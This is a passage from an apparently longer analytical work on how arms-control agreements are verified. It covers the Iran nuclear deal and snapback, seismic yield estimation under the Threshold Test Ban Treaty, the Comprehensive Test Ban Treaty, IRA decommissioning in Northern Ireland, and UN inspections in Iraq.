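The inspectors then reported almost every month in the same form, item by item. In the March edition of the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014), they confirmed that Iran had diluted 74.6 kg of the 20 per cent gas and fed 31.7 kg into conversion. Another IAEA report shows that 38.4 kg was left by May. Iran had finished by 20 July. The IAEA's *Status* report of November 2014 accounts for all 209.1 kg of the original stock: Iran had diluted 108.4 kg and converted 100 kg, 0.6 kg lay under seal as reference material, and the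 inspectors had taken 0.1 kg as samples.

Measured by the stock of gas enriched up to 5 per cent, the freeze held Iran's programme about where it had been. The oxide plant was still under construction in March, so newly enriched gas accumulated until the plant opened. From the start of the freeze to November, Iran produced 2,566 kg of gas enriched up to 5 per cent and fed 2,720 kg into conversion, and it then held 7,395 kg. The inspectors wrote that Iran had not enriched above 5 per cent "at any of its declared facilities", and made no claim about hidden ones.

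The governments missed their one-year target. In July 2014 they extended the freeze to 24 November, and Iran agreed to further measures. By November it had used 25.3 kg of its 20 per cent enriched oxide to make reactor fuel and diluted about 4,100 kg of gas enriched up to 2 per cent back to the natural level. A second extension ran to 30 June 2015, and on that day the governments asked the inspectors to continue "until further communication" (IAEA, 2016). None of the extensions changed the main terms in either side's favour, and neither side let the freeze lapse, though both could have.

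There was no such progress on the IAEA's long-standing questions about whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons in the past. In November 2014 its inspectors reported that Iran had not explained the two points then outstanding (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*), although it was keeping to the freeze. Payments to Iran under the freeze did not depend on those answers, so Iran lost no relief by withholding them.

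### The agreement of 2015 and Implementation Day

On 14 July 2015 the governments concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and the UN Security Council endorsed it six days later in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 enriching centrifuges for 10 years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep its stock of enriched uranium under 300 kg and not enrich at Fordow. It would rebuild the Arak reactor so that it could not produce weapon-grade plutonium. Inspectors would monitor key centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25. In exchange, Iran would get comprehensive relief from nuclear sanctions.

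To settle who would concede first, the negotiators had each side prepare its part before either received anything. Under *Annex V*, the agreement's timetable, commitments came into force on Adoption Day, 90 days after the Security Council's endorsement. The European Union then passed a regulation ending its economic and financial sanctions, and the American president issued waivers, but neither took effect until Implementation Day. Meanwhile Iran removed centrifuges, shipped out or diluted uranium and filled the core vessel of the Arak reactor with concrete.

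Implementation Day had no fixed date. It would come only when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed the measures in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11 of the timetable. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) followed those paragraph numbers and confirmed each measure as of 16 January 2016, from the number of centrifuges to the epoxy resin in the pipes of one disabled cascade. UN, EU and American sanctions relief began the same day. Iran had a strong reason to work quickly, because any delay in completing the measures would also delay the relief.

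In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini described the IAEA's document as essentially a checklist and complained that it gave few details about how Iran had complied. A checklist has an advantage as a trigger, though, because the inspectors could report whether the vessel was full of concrete without having to judge whether Iran was sincere.

The IAEA's board dealt separately with the questions about Iran's past weapons work. It closed the matter on 15 December 2015, a month before Implementation Day, after a final assessment, according to the IAEA's *February 2016 Board Report* (2016). Critics such as FPRI had wanted full disclosure first, because a breakout estimate is harder to judge without knowing how far a state has got with the weapon itself.

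### The later stages and the snapback rule

Two stages remained. Transition Day would come in October 2023, eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Iran would then seek its parliament's ratification of stricter inspection rules, and the American administration would ask Congress to end the sanctions that the president had only waived. On Termination Day, in October 2025, the Security Council would end its involvement.

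The first stage therefore depended on a finding, while the others depended mainly on set dates. Transition Day would arrive in 2023 even if inspectors had never reached their broader conclusion about Iran. Iran could be certain when the restrictions would loosen, but the loosening was not tied to the evidence.

Snapback was the safeguard against Iranian violations in the meantime. It's a rule under which suspended penalties return unless a decision is taken to keep them suspended. The procedure ran as follows:

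1. A government that believed another was violating the agreement complained to the Joint Commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. Foreign ministers then had 15 days. Alongside them or in their place, a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion.
3. If the board's opinion did not settle the dispute, the Joint Commission had up to 5 more days.
4. A complaining government that still saw "significant non-performance" could notify the Security Council.
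5. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so.
6. If the Council did not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Without extensions, the process took about 65 days. Unlike Baruch's plan, the 2015 agreement kept the veto but changed what it could block. Sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue their suspension, so the United States, Britain or France could restore them by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it.

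The snapback rule had three weaknesses. First, Iran had declared that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so a government could not use snapback for a small violation without risking the whole agreement. Second, lifting sanctions had depended on a finding by the IAEA, but restoring them required no independent certification, and the complaining government judged for itself what counted as significant non-performance. Third, Iran had no equivalent remedy if the United States broke its promises. It could only complain and then reduce its own compliance.

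### American withdrawal and the return of UN sanctions

The United States withdrew from the agreement and reimposed sanctions in May 2018, although the IAEA was still certifying that Iran complied, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began suspending parts of the agreement in May 2019. By late February 2020, breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*.

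That August the United States itself tried to start snapback. Craft (2020), the American ambassador to the UN, argued in *The United States has an explicit right to initiate snapback* that the wording of the resolution still gave Washington that right despite its withdrawal. The UN sanctions did not return for another five years.

In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the agreement altogether. Inspectors later verified enrichment up to 60 per cent and a stock nearly 50 times the limit, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). In June 2025 Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war, during which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 28 August, France, Germany and Britain notified the Security Council of significant non-performance. They had to act before Termination Day, 18 October, when snapback itself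 would expire. On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the sanctions by six months (Jewish Virtual Library, 2025), and the 30 days ended on the 27th without a resolution to keep the sanctions suspended.

The default worked as written, but governments disagree about whether it did. The three European governments hold that six earlier sanctions resolutions are back in force. China, Russia and Iran call the notification void, partly on the grounds that the Europeans had failed to keep their own commitments, and say that the entire resolution expired on 18 October. By that date the IAEA had no information on the state of Iran's enriched uranium. The United States and Iran produced a memorandum in June 2026, but inspectors still lack the access they had during the freeze.

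### The critics and the record

Critics said that the freeze conceded enrichment at the outset, and they were right. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, but under the 2013 text the final settlement would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme". FPRI reported that the American side first proposed a limit of 1,500 centrifuges and by early 2015 was considering 4,000 to 6,500. The final figure of 5,060 fell within that range. The Arms Control Association reported that when the limits took effect, President Rouhani said everyone had now accepted Iran's nuclear rights.

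Defenders replied that demanding zero enrichment had not achieved it. Iran was adding centrifuges in 2013 while under heavy sanctions. Under the agreement, it went from about 19,000 installed centrifuges to 6,104, and many of the surplus machines went into storage at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. James Clapper, the American director of national intelligence, told the Senate in February 2016 that the world was well placed to detect changes at declared plants quickly. His claim covered only declared plants, and it does not answer the objection that Iran kept its knowledge and could later expand again.

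The critics also argued that relief would weaken the pressure on Iran before it had made its main concessions. But Iran removed two thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium after two years of partial relief, which counts against this argument. Nobody can know whether harsher sanctions in 2014 would have brought a stricter agreement. The pressure after 2018 brought no better terms in the years that followed, and Iran's programme grew. This is an imperfect test, however, because Iran was also responding to the American withdrawal from an agreement that Iran had been keeping.

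The freeze and the final agreement should therefore be judged separately. The freeze removed Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, stopped expansion at three sites and lasted until a fuller agreement replaced it. It added little to breakout time and was not meant to settle how large Iran's programme should be. The 2015 agreement lengthened breakout time much more. It broke down without any finding that Iran had violated it, and better inspection would not have prevented the American withdrawal.

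Under the 2015 agreement, American sanctions relief depended on presidential waivers, and the administration would not ask Congress for permanent repeal for eight years. Both this agreement and the earlier interim deal committed the administration to refrain from new sanctions while "acting consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". That promise was enough for a six-month freeze, which the president who made it could renew himself. The 2015 agreement needed the promise to last through at least two presidential elections, but the president elected in the first one withdrew from the agreement.

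## Testing verification before ratifying limits on nuclear tests

Iran's sanctions relief depended on what inspectors found Iran had done, whereas ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was delayed until there was evidence that the method for measuring explosions worked. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1974. It barred underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, which is equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for nuclear explosions used in civil engineering. The US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990.

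The negotiators deferred even the size of the limit. A Soviet delegate recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that a limit of one megaton (1,000 kilotons) would have been hard to justify abroad. The delegation left the decision to the two leaders, and he expected them to choose a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons.

### Observing a limit before ratification

In 1976 each government announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit until ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. International law also requires a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless the state has said that it will not ratify. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, applies this rule to both countries.

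The limit on nuclear tests was the interim measure, and American ratification was the deferred decision. Ratification depended on the Senate's confidence that the United States could measure Soviet tests, so one party judged for itself whether the condition had been met. Nobody had set a deadline for ratification, and the limit continued by default.

Governments have often shown restraint without a ratified treaty. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not (Bunn and Holloway, *Arms Control without Treaties*, 1998). Soviet testing paused, and the two countries soon negotiated a treaty banning all but underground tests. Bunn and Holloway find that such offers worked best when the country that moved first specified what it wanted in return.

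Informal restraint is easy to reverse and rarely includes inspection. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Six years later, the United States still did not know how many of the Russian warheads had been dismantled, according to *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997).

The original treaty setting the 150-kiloton limit required each country to hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each geologically distinct test area, but only after ratification. The Senate would not ratify the treaty, partly because it doubted the accuracy of yield measurements, and without ratification the United States could not get data that might have improved them. Many experts doubted the data would have helped much, because the treaty provided no independent check on the yields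 a country reported.

### From seismic waves to yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. Seismologists measure the first ones to reach distant stations, called P waves. They divide the height of the wave by the duration of one cycle, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the magnitude, m_b, which is related to the yield Y in kilotons by

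m_b = a + b log Y

The logarithm is to base 10, and seismologists find a and b from explosions whose yields they know. The US government kept its own constants secret, but researchers have published others. The second formula below appears in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions by network averaged teleseismic P-wave spectra* (2009) and applies to the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

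- Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a test exactly at the limit has these magnitudes:

- Nevada: 3.92 + 0.81 × 2.176 = 5.683
- Semipalatinsk: 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082

Now suppose an American analyst records a magnitude of 6.082 from a lawful Soviet test and uses the Nevada constants:

log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669, so Y = 467 kilotons

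The test would look more than three times as large as the legal limit. Any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

The two sites differ because the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well. American analysts had mainly Nevada tests to work from, so they subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before calculating the yield. The result depends heavily on the size of that correction:

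| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

With these constants, an error of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction and that the government raised it several times. Each increase lowered the estimated yields of past Soviet tests.

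A similar dispute arose over India's tests of May 1998. One group of seismologists used the Semipalatinsk formula to estimate a yield of 12 kilotons. The 2009 paper on those tests argues that the formula does not suit the Indian site and that the yield was about 60 kilotons.

### The charge of Soviet cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. The seismic evidence for this was weak. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it when analysts used the same method. Because measurements vary at random, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will seem slightly too large.

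Critics also pointed out that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site had grown about two years after the signing. They inferred that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then gone beyond it. But the site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may also have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. Sykes and colleagues, whose calculations the Office reproduces, estimated the yields of the six largest Kazakh tests between 1976 and 1986. Their estimates averaged 153 kilotons using P waves alone and 150 kilotons when they included surface waves where available.

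American officials usually described their yield estimates as accurate to a factor of two. If the estimate was 150 kilotons, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons. Seismologists could narrow this range by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic waves. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5.

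A cheating state could not rely on random error to hide a series of large tests, because each additional test would raise the chance of a reading clearly above the limit. But neither more tests nor more methods would correct a systematic error caused by the site's geology. To correct that error, the Americans had to find out the yield of a Soviet explosion independently and compare it with the magnitude that distant stations recorded.

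### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats resolve the dispute. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* recounts that the two sides agreed to compare their methods on real explosions. The two governments committed to the experiment at the Washington summit that December, according to a statement by President Reagan (Reagan Library, 1988).

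The first explosion, named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured the yield at each site. The Soviet team in Nevada included specialists from both main Soviet weapons laboratories, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave from the explosion spreads, it crushes and short-circuits more of the cable. Equipment at the surface tracks how quickly the working length shrinks, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, explains that a larger explosion initially produces a faster shock wave. Analysts can therefore calculate the yield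 if they know the properties of the rock.

Soviet scientists measured the shock waves with their own equipment, and seismic stations recorded both explosions. The experiment gave the Americans an independent measurement of a Soviet explosion to compare with its seismic magnitude. A later seismic estimate put the Semipalatinsk explosion at about 112 kilotons. The experiment tested instruments and could not show whether either country had kept to the limit in the past, but it gave analysts a better basis for judging old records. Tools for checking AI training could be tested jointly in a similar way.

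President Reagan said after the second test that the results should allow the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library). A few months earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had questioned whether routine use was necessary. It expected seismic methods at a calibrated site to be accurate to a factor of 1.3, the same as CORRTEX. At that accuracy, estimates for a 150-kiloton test would normally fall between 115 and 195 kilotons. A few on-site measurements would be enough to calibrate the distant stations, so foreign teams would not have to attend every large test.

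The calibration also changed American views of past Soviet conduct. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that on-site measurements, new analytical methods and better knowledge of the geology had lowered American estimates of Soviet yields. The committee ruled out any major violation but did not rule out a few slight ones. A later study, *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, also drew on yields that Soviet scientists had published in 1989. Shagan River was the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union held its biggest tests. According to the study, the largest underground explosion there had a yield of 193 kilotons and took place in July 1973, a year before the treaty was signed.

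### The protocols and ratification in 1990

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. Each country could send inspectors to the other's test site for tests above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the shock wave at the site and record the explosion at seismic stations inside the testing country. Each government had to define the boundaries of its test sites and provide geological data.

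The thresholds of 35 and 50 kilotons were set low to make it harder to cheat on the 150-kiloton limit. A state can muffle an explosion's seismic waves by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Without inspectors, a cheating state would only have to make a 300-kiloton test look like one of 150. Under the protocols, it would have to make the test look like one of about 35, because inspectors at a larger declared test would find the cavity. The committee estimated that a suitable cavity would take years to build in secret and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

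As Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict, the inspections created a security risk, because Soviet inspectors in Nevada might learn about American weapons. The committee found that the administration had not finished assessing this risk. The protocols allowed the United States to escort the inspectors and required devices that limited what their instruments could record. According to *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance* (Boren 1990), the president's national security adviser promised to protect vulnerable programmes. This satisfied Senator Boren, the committee's chairman, who did not want to delay the treaty because the United States could lose a chance to monitor a Soviet test.

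The Senate approved both treaties in September 1990 by 98 votes to none, and they entered into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the ratification to the success of the joint experiments. The experiments resolved the objection that had delayed ratification, but politics had also become more favourable. By 1990 the Cold War was ending, and none of the administration's witnesses before Boren's committee expected the Soviet Union to try to evade the limit. Ratification also didn't require the United States to restrict its testing further, since it had already been observing the limit for 14 years.

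### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The 1974 treaty also committed both governments to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban nuclear explosions of any size, opened for signature on 24 September 1996 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021). It will enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. While the ratifications were pending, an international commission in Vienna began building the monitoring network.

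The planned network has 337 stations and laboratories, and by 2025 the commission had certified just over 300 of them as meeting its technical standards. The stations detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, as well as radioactive particles and gases. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), seismic stations can detect and identify underground explosions of about one kiloton or less anywhere in the world. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably below one kiloton. These tests were a harder trial than the 1988 experiment because North Korea gave the network no help.

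President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against; approval required 67. Opponents mainly argued that the United States could not detect very small tests and could not be sure its own warheads would keep working if it never tested them.

Much of the monitoring network did not exist at the time of the vote, so senators had reason to doubt how well it would work. Better monitoring has since weakened the first argument, but it does not address the second, which is about American weapons. It also could not remove the political obstacles that Bunn and Rhinelander had identified two years before the vote. The Republican platform of 1996 opposed a comprehensive ban, and no important industry would lobby for one, whereas chemical manufacturers had lobbied for the treaty on chemical weapons.

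The first argument also still applies, because the ban covers explosions of any size and states can conduct very small tests inside sealed underground vessels. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy for very low-yield nuclear test verification* (2026) proposes that inspectors estimate the yield by measuring radiation from the debris and the vessel wall. This would require on-site inspections, which the treaty permits only after it enters into force. As in 1974, some of the evidence sceptics want will be available only after ratification.

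In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment had outlined a more gradual route. Governments would first ban tests above 10 kilotons, which existing methods could monitor well, and build a network designed to monitor tests down to one or two kilotons. After the network had run for some years, they would lower the limit to whatever level it had proved able to verify. The Office acknowledged that seismic monitoring would always be unreliable below some yield, so governments that wanted a complete ban would have to decide whether its benefits outweighed the risk of very small violations.

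Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin said this put Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. His reason was unrelated to the quality of the monitoring, and Russia said its stations would keep sending data.

In 1997, Bunn and Rhinelander proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers pledge not to test until the treaty entered into force. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary then said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Thirty years after it opened for signature, the treaty is not in force. According to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, nine of the 44 states have yet to ratify it. Of the nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel,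 Russia and the United States have signed it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not.

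## Who certifies that weapons have been given up

The US Senate could rely on American scientists and their instruments to monitor Soviet tests. Rifles and explosives in hidden stores are harder to verify because no one can count them from a distance. Someone has to inspect them in person, and the other side has to believe that person's report.

A certifier needs a mandate that states what it must determine and what follows from its finding. It needs access to the weapons, and to people and records that show how many there were. It needs a standard of proof, including a baseline to compare with the weapons it sees. The side that must make the next concession also has to accept its findings. The IAEA had all of these in January 2016, when its report led to sanctions relief for Iran the same day.

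Acceptance depends on how easily the sceptical side thinks the certifier could be fooled. Suppose Belmar believes there is a 30 per cent chance that Arvia has handed over all its rocket engines. The chief inspector then reports that it has. If this is true, she would report it 95 per cent of the time. If Belmar thinks she would wrongly report it in 10 per cent of the cases where Arvia had hidden some engines, her report should raise Belmar's estimate to

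(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.80

If Belmar thinks Arvia could fool the inspector half the time, the same report raises Belmar's estimate only to 45 per cent. The inspector could be more convincing if she published her count and photographs, but Arvia may refuse to admit her on those terms. The commission that verified disarmament in Northern Ireland faced this choice for eight years.

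### The Mitchell report

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought since about 1970 to end British rule in Northern Ireland, and loyalist paramilitaries to keep it. The conflict killed about 3,500 people. Both sides declared ceasefires in 1994. The British government and the unionist parties, which wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, then insisted that the IRA start disarming before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could join negotiations. Republicans replied that nobody had asked for this before the ceasefire, and that the IRA would never have declared one if they had.

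In November 1995 the British and Irish governments asked three outsiders for advice. The International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), chaired by the former US senator George Mitchell, concluded that no paramilitary group would give up weapons before talks. It thought both sides had reasonable concerns. Unionists feared that the IRA would use threats to influence the talks, while republicans suspected that the demand to disarm first was a way of avoiding talks. Mitchell's group suggested some disarmament during the negotiations, so that small steps on weapons and political progress would encourage each other. All participants would first commit to six principles, which included exclusively peaceful methods and total disarmament, verified by an independent commission.

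Mitchell's group took account of what armed groups would tolerate when it wrote its guidelines. The process should not look like surrender. An armed group could hand over its weapons, leave them for collection, reveal where they were or destroy them itself, provided that the commission could verify their destruction. The law would protect the people involved from prosecution and exempt the weapons from forensic examination. The commission could use police data as a baseline, and Mitchell's group had already received official estimates of the arsenals, which it believed were accurate. The commission would report its progress to the "relevant parties", but the guidelines did not require it to publish an inventory or photographs.

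The IRA ended its ceasefire in February 1996 with a bomb in London that killed two people. It declared another in July 1997, after a change of government in Britain, and Sinn Féin entered the talks that September. The talks produced an agreement without any paramilitary group disarming.

### An agreement with a vague clause

The Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998 created a devolved government in which unionists and Irish nationalists would share power. Its disarmament clause applied to the political parties, not to the IRA. The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to bring about the disarmament of all paramilitaries within two years of the May 1998 referendums on the agreement. The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning, which the British and Irish governments had set up in 1997, was responsible for certifying disarmament. Its chairman was John de Chastelain,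 a Canadian general who had served with Mitchell.

The clause did not say when disarmament had to start or make Sinn Féin's seats in government depend on it. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to David Trimble, the leader of the largest unionist party, that in his view disarmament should begin immediately, but the letter did not bind republicans. Unionists took the agreement to mean that the IRA would disarm before or soon after Sinn Féin took office. Republicans pointed out that the text placed disarmament "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement", which also included police reform and British troop reductions. The vague wording probably made agreement possible, as Ginsburg and Dixon's theory of decision costs would suggest, but it left the commission with a mandate to verify disarmament that nobody was clearly obliged to carry out.

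Trimble agreed to form a government with Sinn Féin in December 1999, on the understanding that the IRA would soon begin giving up its weapons. At the end of January, de Chastelain's commission reported that the IRA had not told it when disarmament would start. The British government suspended the devolved institutions on 11 February 2000 to prevent Trimble from resigning, and the IRA broke off contact with the commission.

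A more limited measure ended the deadlock. In May the IRA promised to put its arms "completely and verifiably" beyond use, and meanwhile to let two outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps. They were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had negotiated for the African National Congress at the end of apartheid. The devolved government returned on 30 May. In June the two men reported that they had seen a substantial quantity of weapons and explosives in secure storage, and had made sure nobody could remove any without their noticing. They found the dumps undisturbed when they returned in October and again the following year.

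The inspections amounted to a freeze on part of the arsenal, and they gave the IRA a way to show good faith without destroying anything. But the inspectors could vouch only for the dumps that the IRA chose to show them, and they could not tell how large the rest of the arsenal was. Trimble resigned in July 2001 because the IRA had still not put any weapons out of use. The British government twice suspended the institutions for a day to gain time.

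### What secrecy bought and what it cost

The IRA carried out its first act of disarmament in October 2001. Trimble's resignation had put the power-sharing government at risk, and American pressure had grown since the arrest of three Irish republicans in Colombia in August and the attacks of 11 September. De Chastelain's commission witnessed this act and the later ones, and each time the IRA insisted that the details stay confidential.

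| Date | What the commission announced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | The IRA had put a quantity of arms, ammunition and explosives beyond use | Trimble returned as first minister |
| April 2002 | The quantity was "varied and substantial" | The government continued until October |
| October 2003 | The quantity was larger than before and included heavy weapons | Trimble halted a deal to restore the government |
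| September 2005 | The IRA had put all its arms beyond use | The largest unionist party refused to believe it |

In October 2002 the British government suspended the institutions again, after police investigating an alleged republican spy ring searched Sinn Féin's offices at the parliament building. A year later, the parties planned to end the suspension in three steps. The IRA would disarm further, de Chastelain would report on it, and Trimble would then agree to return to government. De Chastelain had witnessed the largest act of disarmament so far, but at his press conference he could not say how many weapons there were. Trimble said this was not enough to persuade unionists, and put the deal on hold the same day. In the election that November, Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the 1998 agreement, overtook Trimble's party. Unionists had other grievances, including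 police reform and the early release of prisoners, so secrecy was only one cause of his defeat.

The dispute over proof peaked in December 2004. Paisley wanted photographs of the weapons. The two governments proposed that the commission take them, show them to the parties and publish them when a new government took office. The IRA offered to let two clergymen watch but refused the photographs, which it regarded as humiliating. Paisley had made agreement harder by saying publicly that the IRA ought to be humiliated. The talks failed. Later that month robbers stole £26.5 million from a Belfast bank, and the police blamed the IRA.

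In July 2005 the IRA ordered an end to its armed campaign. On 26 September the commission reported that the IRA had put its whole arsenal beyond use. It based this judgement on what its members had seen and counted, the security services' estimates of what the IRA held, and the IRA's assurance that nothing was left. Harold Good, a Methodist minister, and Alec Reid, a Catholic priest, had watched the process and said they were certain it was genuine. Paisley objected that there were no photographs and no inventory, and that the IRA had approved the witnesses.

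Secrecy seems to have been essential to IRA cooperation. In 2004 the IRA refused to let its disarmament be photographed, even though Sinn Féin, its political ally, would have entered government in return. But secrecy also left unionists with only the word of a few men, and Paisley did not agree to share power until 18 months after the disarmament was certified. In the meantime, a separate monitoring commission reported in 2006 that the IRA had moved away from terrorism, and Sinn Féin voted in January 2007 to support the police. The devolved government returned on 8 May 2007 under Paisley and Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander. The certification was necessary for that result, but unionist leaders acted on it only after watching republican conduct for more than a year.

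### Iraq and a reward that disappeared

On paper, Iraq's incentive to disarm was much clearer. After the Gulf War, the Security Council's Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would verify most of this, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq depended on oil, so it had a great deal to gain from paragraph 22, which would end the embargo on its exports once the Council had approved a compensation fund for war damage and agreed that Iraq had completed these steps.

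The inspectors reported to the Security Council, and the embargo could end only if the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. The United States could veto that finding and keep the embargo in place, however positive the reports were. Under the snapback rule in the 2015 Iran agreement, a veto would instead bring sanctions back.

American leaders soon gave Iraq reason to expect such a veto. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power, and his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, said much the same. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. That November President Clinton said sanctions would last as long as Saddam did. If American policy would stay the same whatever inspectors found, full disclosure would expose Iraq's secrets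 without getting sanctions lifted.

These statements do not explain all of Iraq's conduct. Iraq gave the UN a false account of its weapons in April 1991, before Bush spoke. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, judge that full compliance was unlikely from the start, since Saddam had accepted the terms under duress and believed his regime was at stake. Even so, the American position weakened whatever reason he had to change course, and made it harder to tell whether Iraq was obstructing inspectors to hide weapons or because it saw nothing to gain from helping them.

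Iraq then made it almost impossible to prove that it had given up its weapons. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had concealed from inspectors, without witnesses or full records. When it later admitted this, UNSCOM had to dig up fragments and try to match them with incomplete documents. The inspectors knew roughly how many weapons Iraq had bought or made, and any they could not account for looked like a hidden stock. Mitchell's guidelines, by contrast, would allow armed groups to destroy their own weapons only if a commission could verify it.

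The inspectors nevertheless destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions and uncovered a biological weapons programme, which Iraq admitted in full only after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995. By the later 1990s, according to Koch and colleagues, UNSCOM's last chairman was stressing Iraq's failures to comply, while the head of the IAEA stressed its compliance. They suggest that the two men may have applied different standards, or that Iraq may have been more open about its nuclear work. The Security Council was also divided, and of its permanent members only the United States and Britain still demanded complete compliance.

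Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in October 1998. The inspectors withdrew in mid-December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. Koch and colleagues call the strikes counterproductive. UNSCOM never returned, and Iraq had no UN weapons inspectors until a successor body began work in November 2002. That body had found no stockpiles when it left in March 2003, ahead of the American-led invasion.

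After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with free access to sites and captured officials, searched the country. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991, had ended its nuclear weapons programme that year and had no militarily significant stocks left. It found some old chemical shells, and concluded that Saddam had wanted to be able to resume weapons production once sanctions ended. Iraq had therefore mostly disarmed, but it had not proved this as required, and the proof came only after the war.

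### Do monitors make settlements last?

The certifier's effect is hard to isolate in Northern Ireland and Iraq because so much else was happening at once. Statistical studies compare more settlements, but they measure whether peace lasts, not whether anyone gives up weapons.

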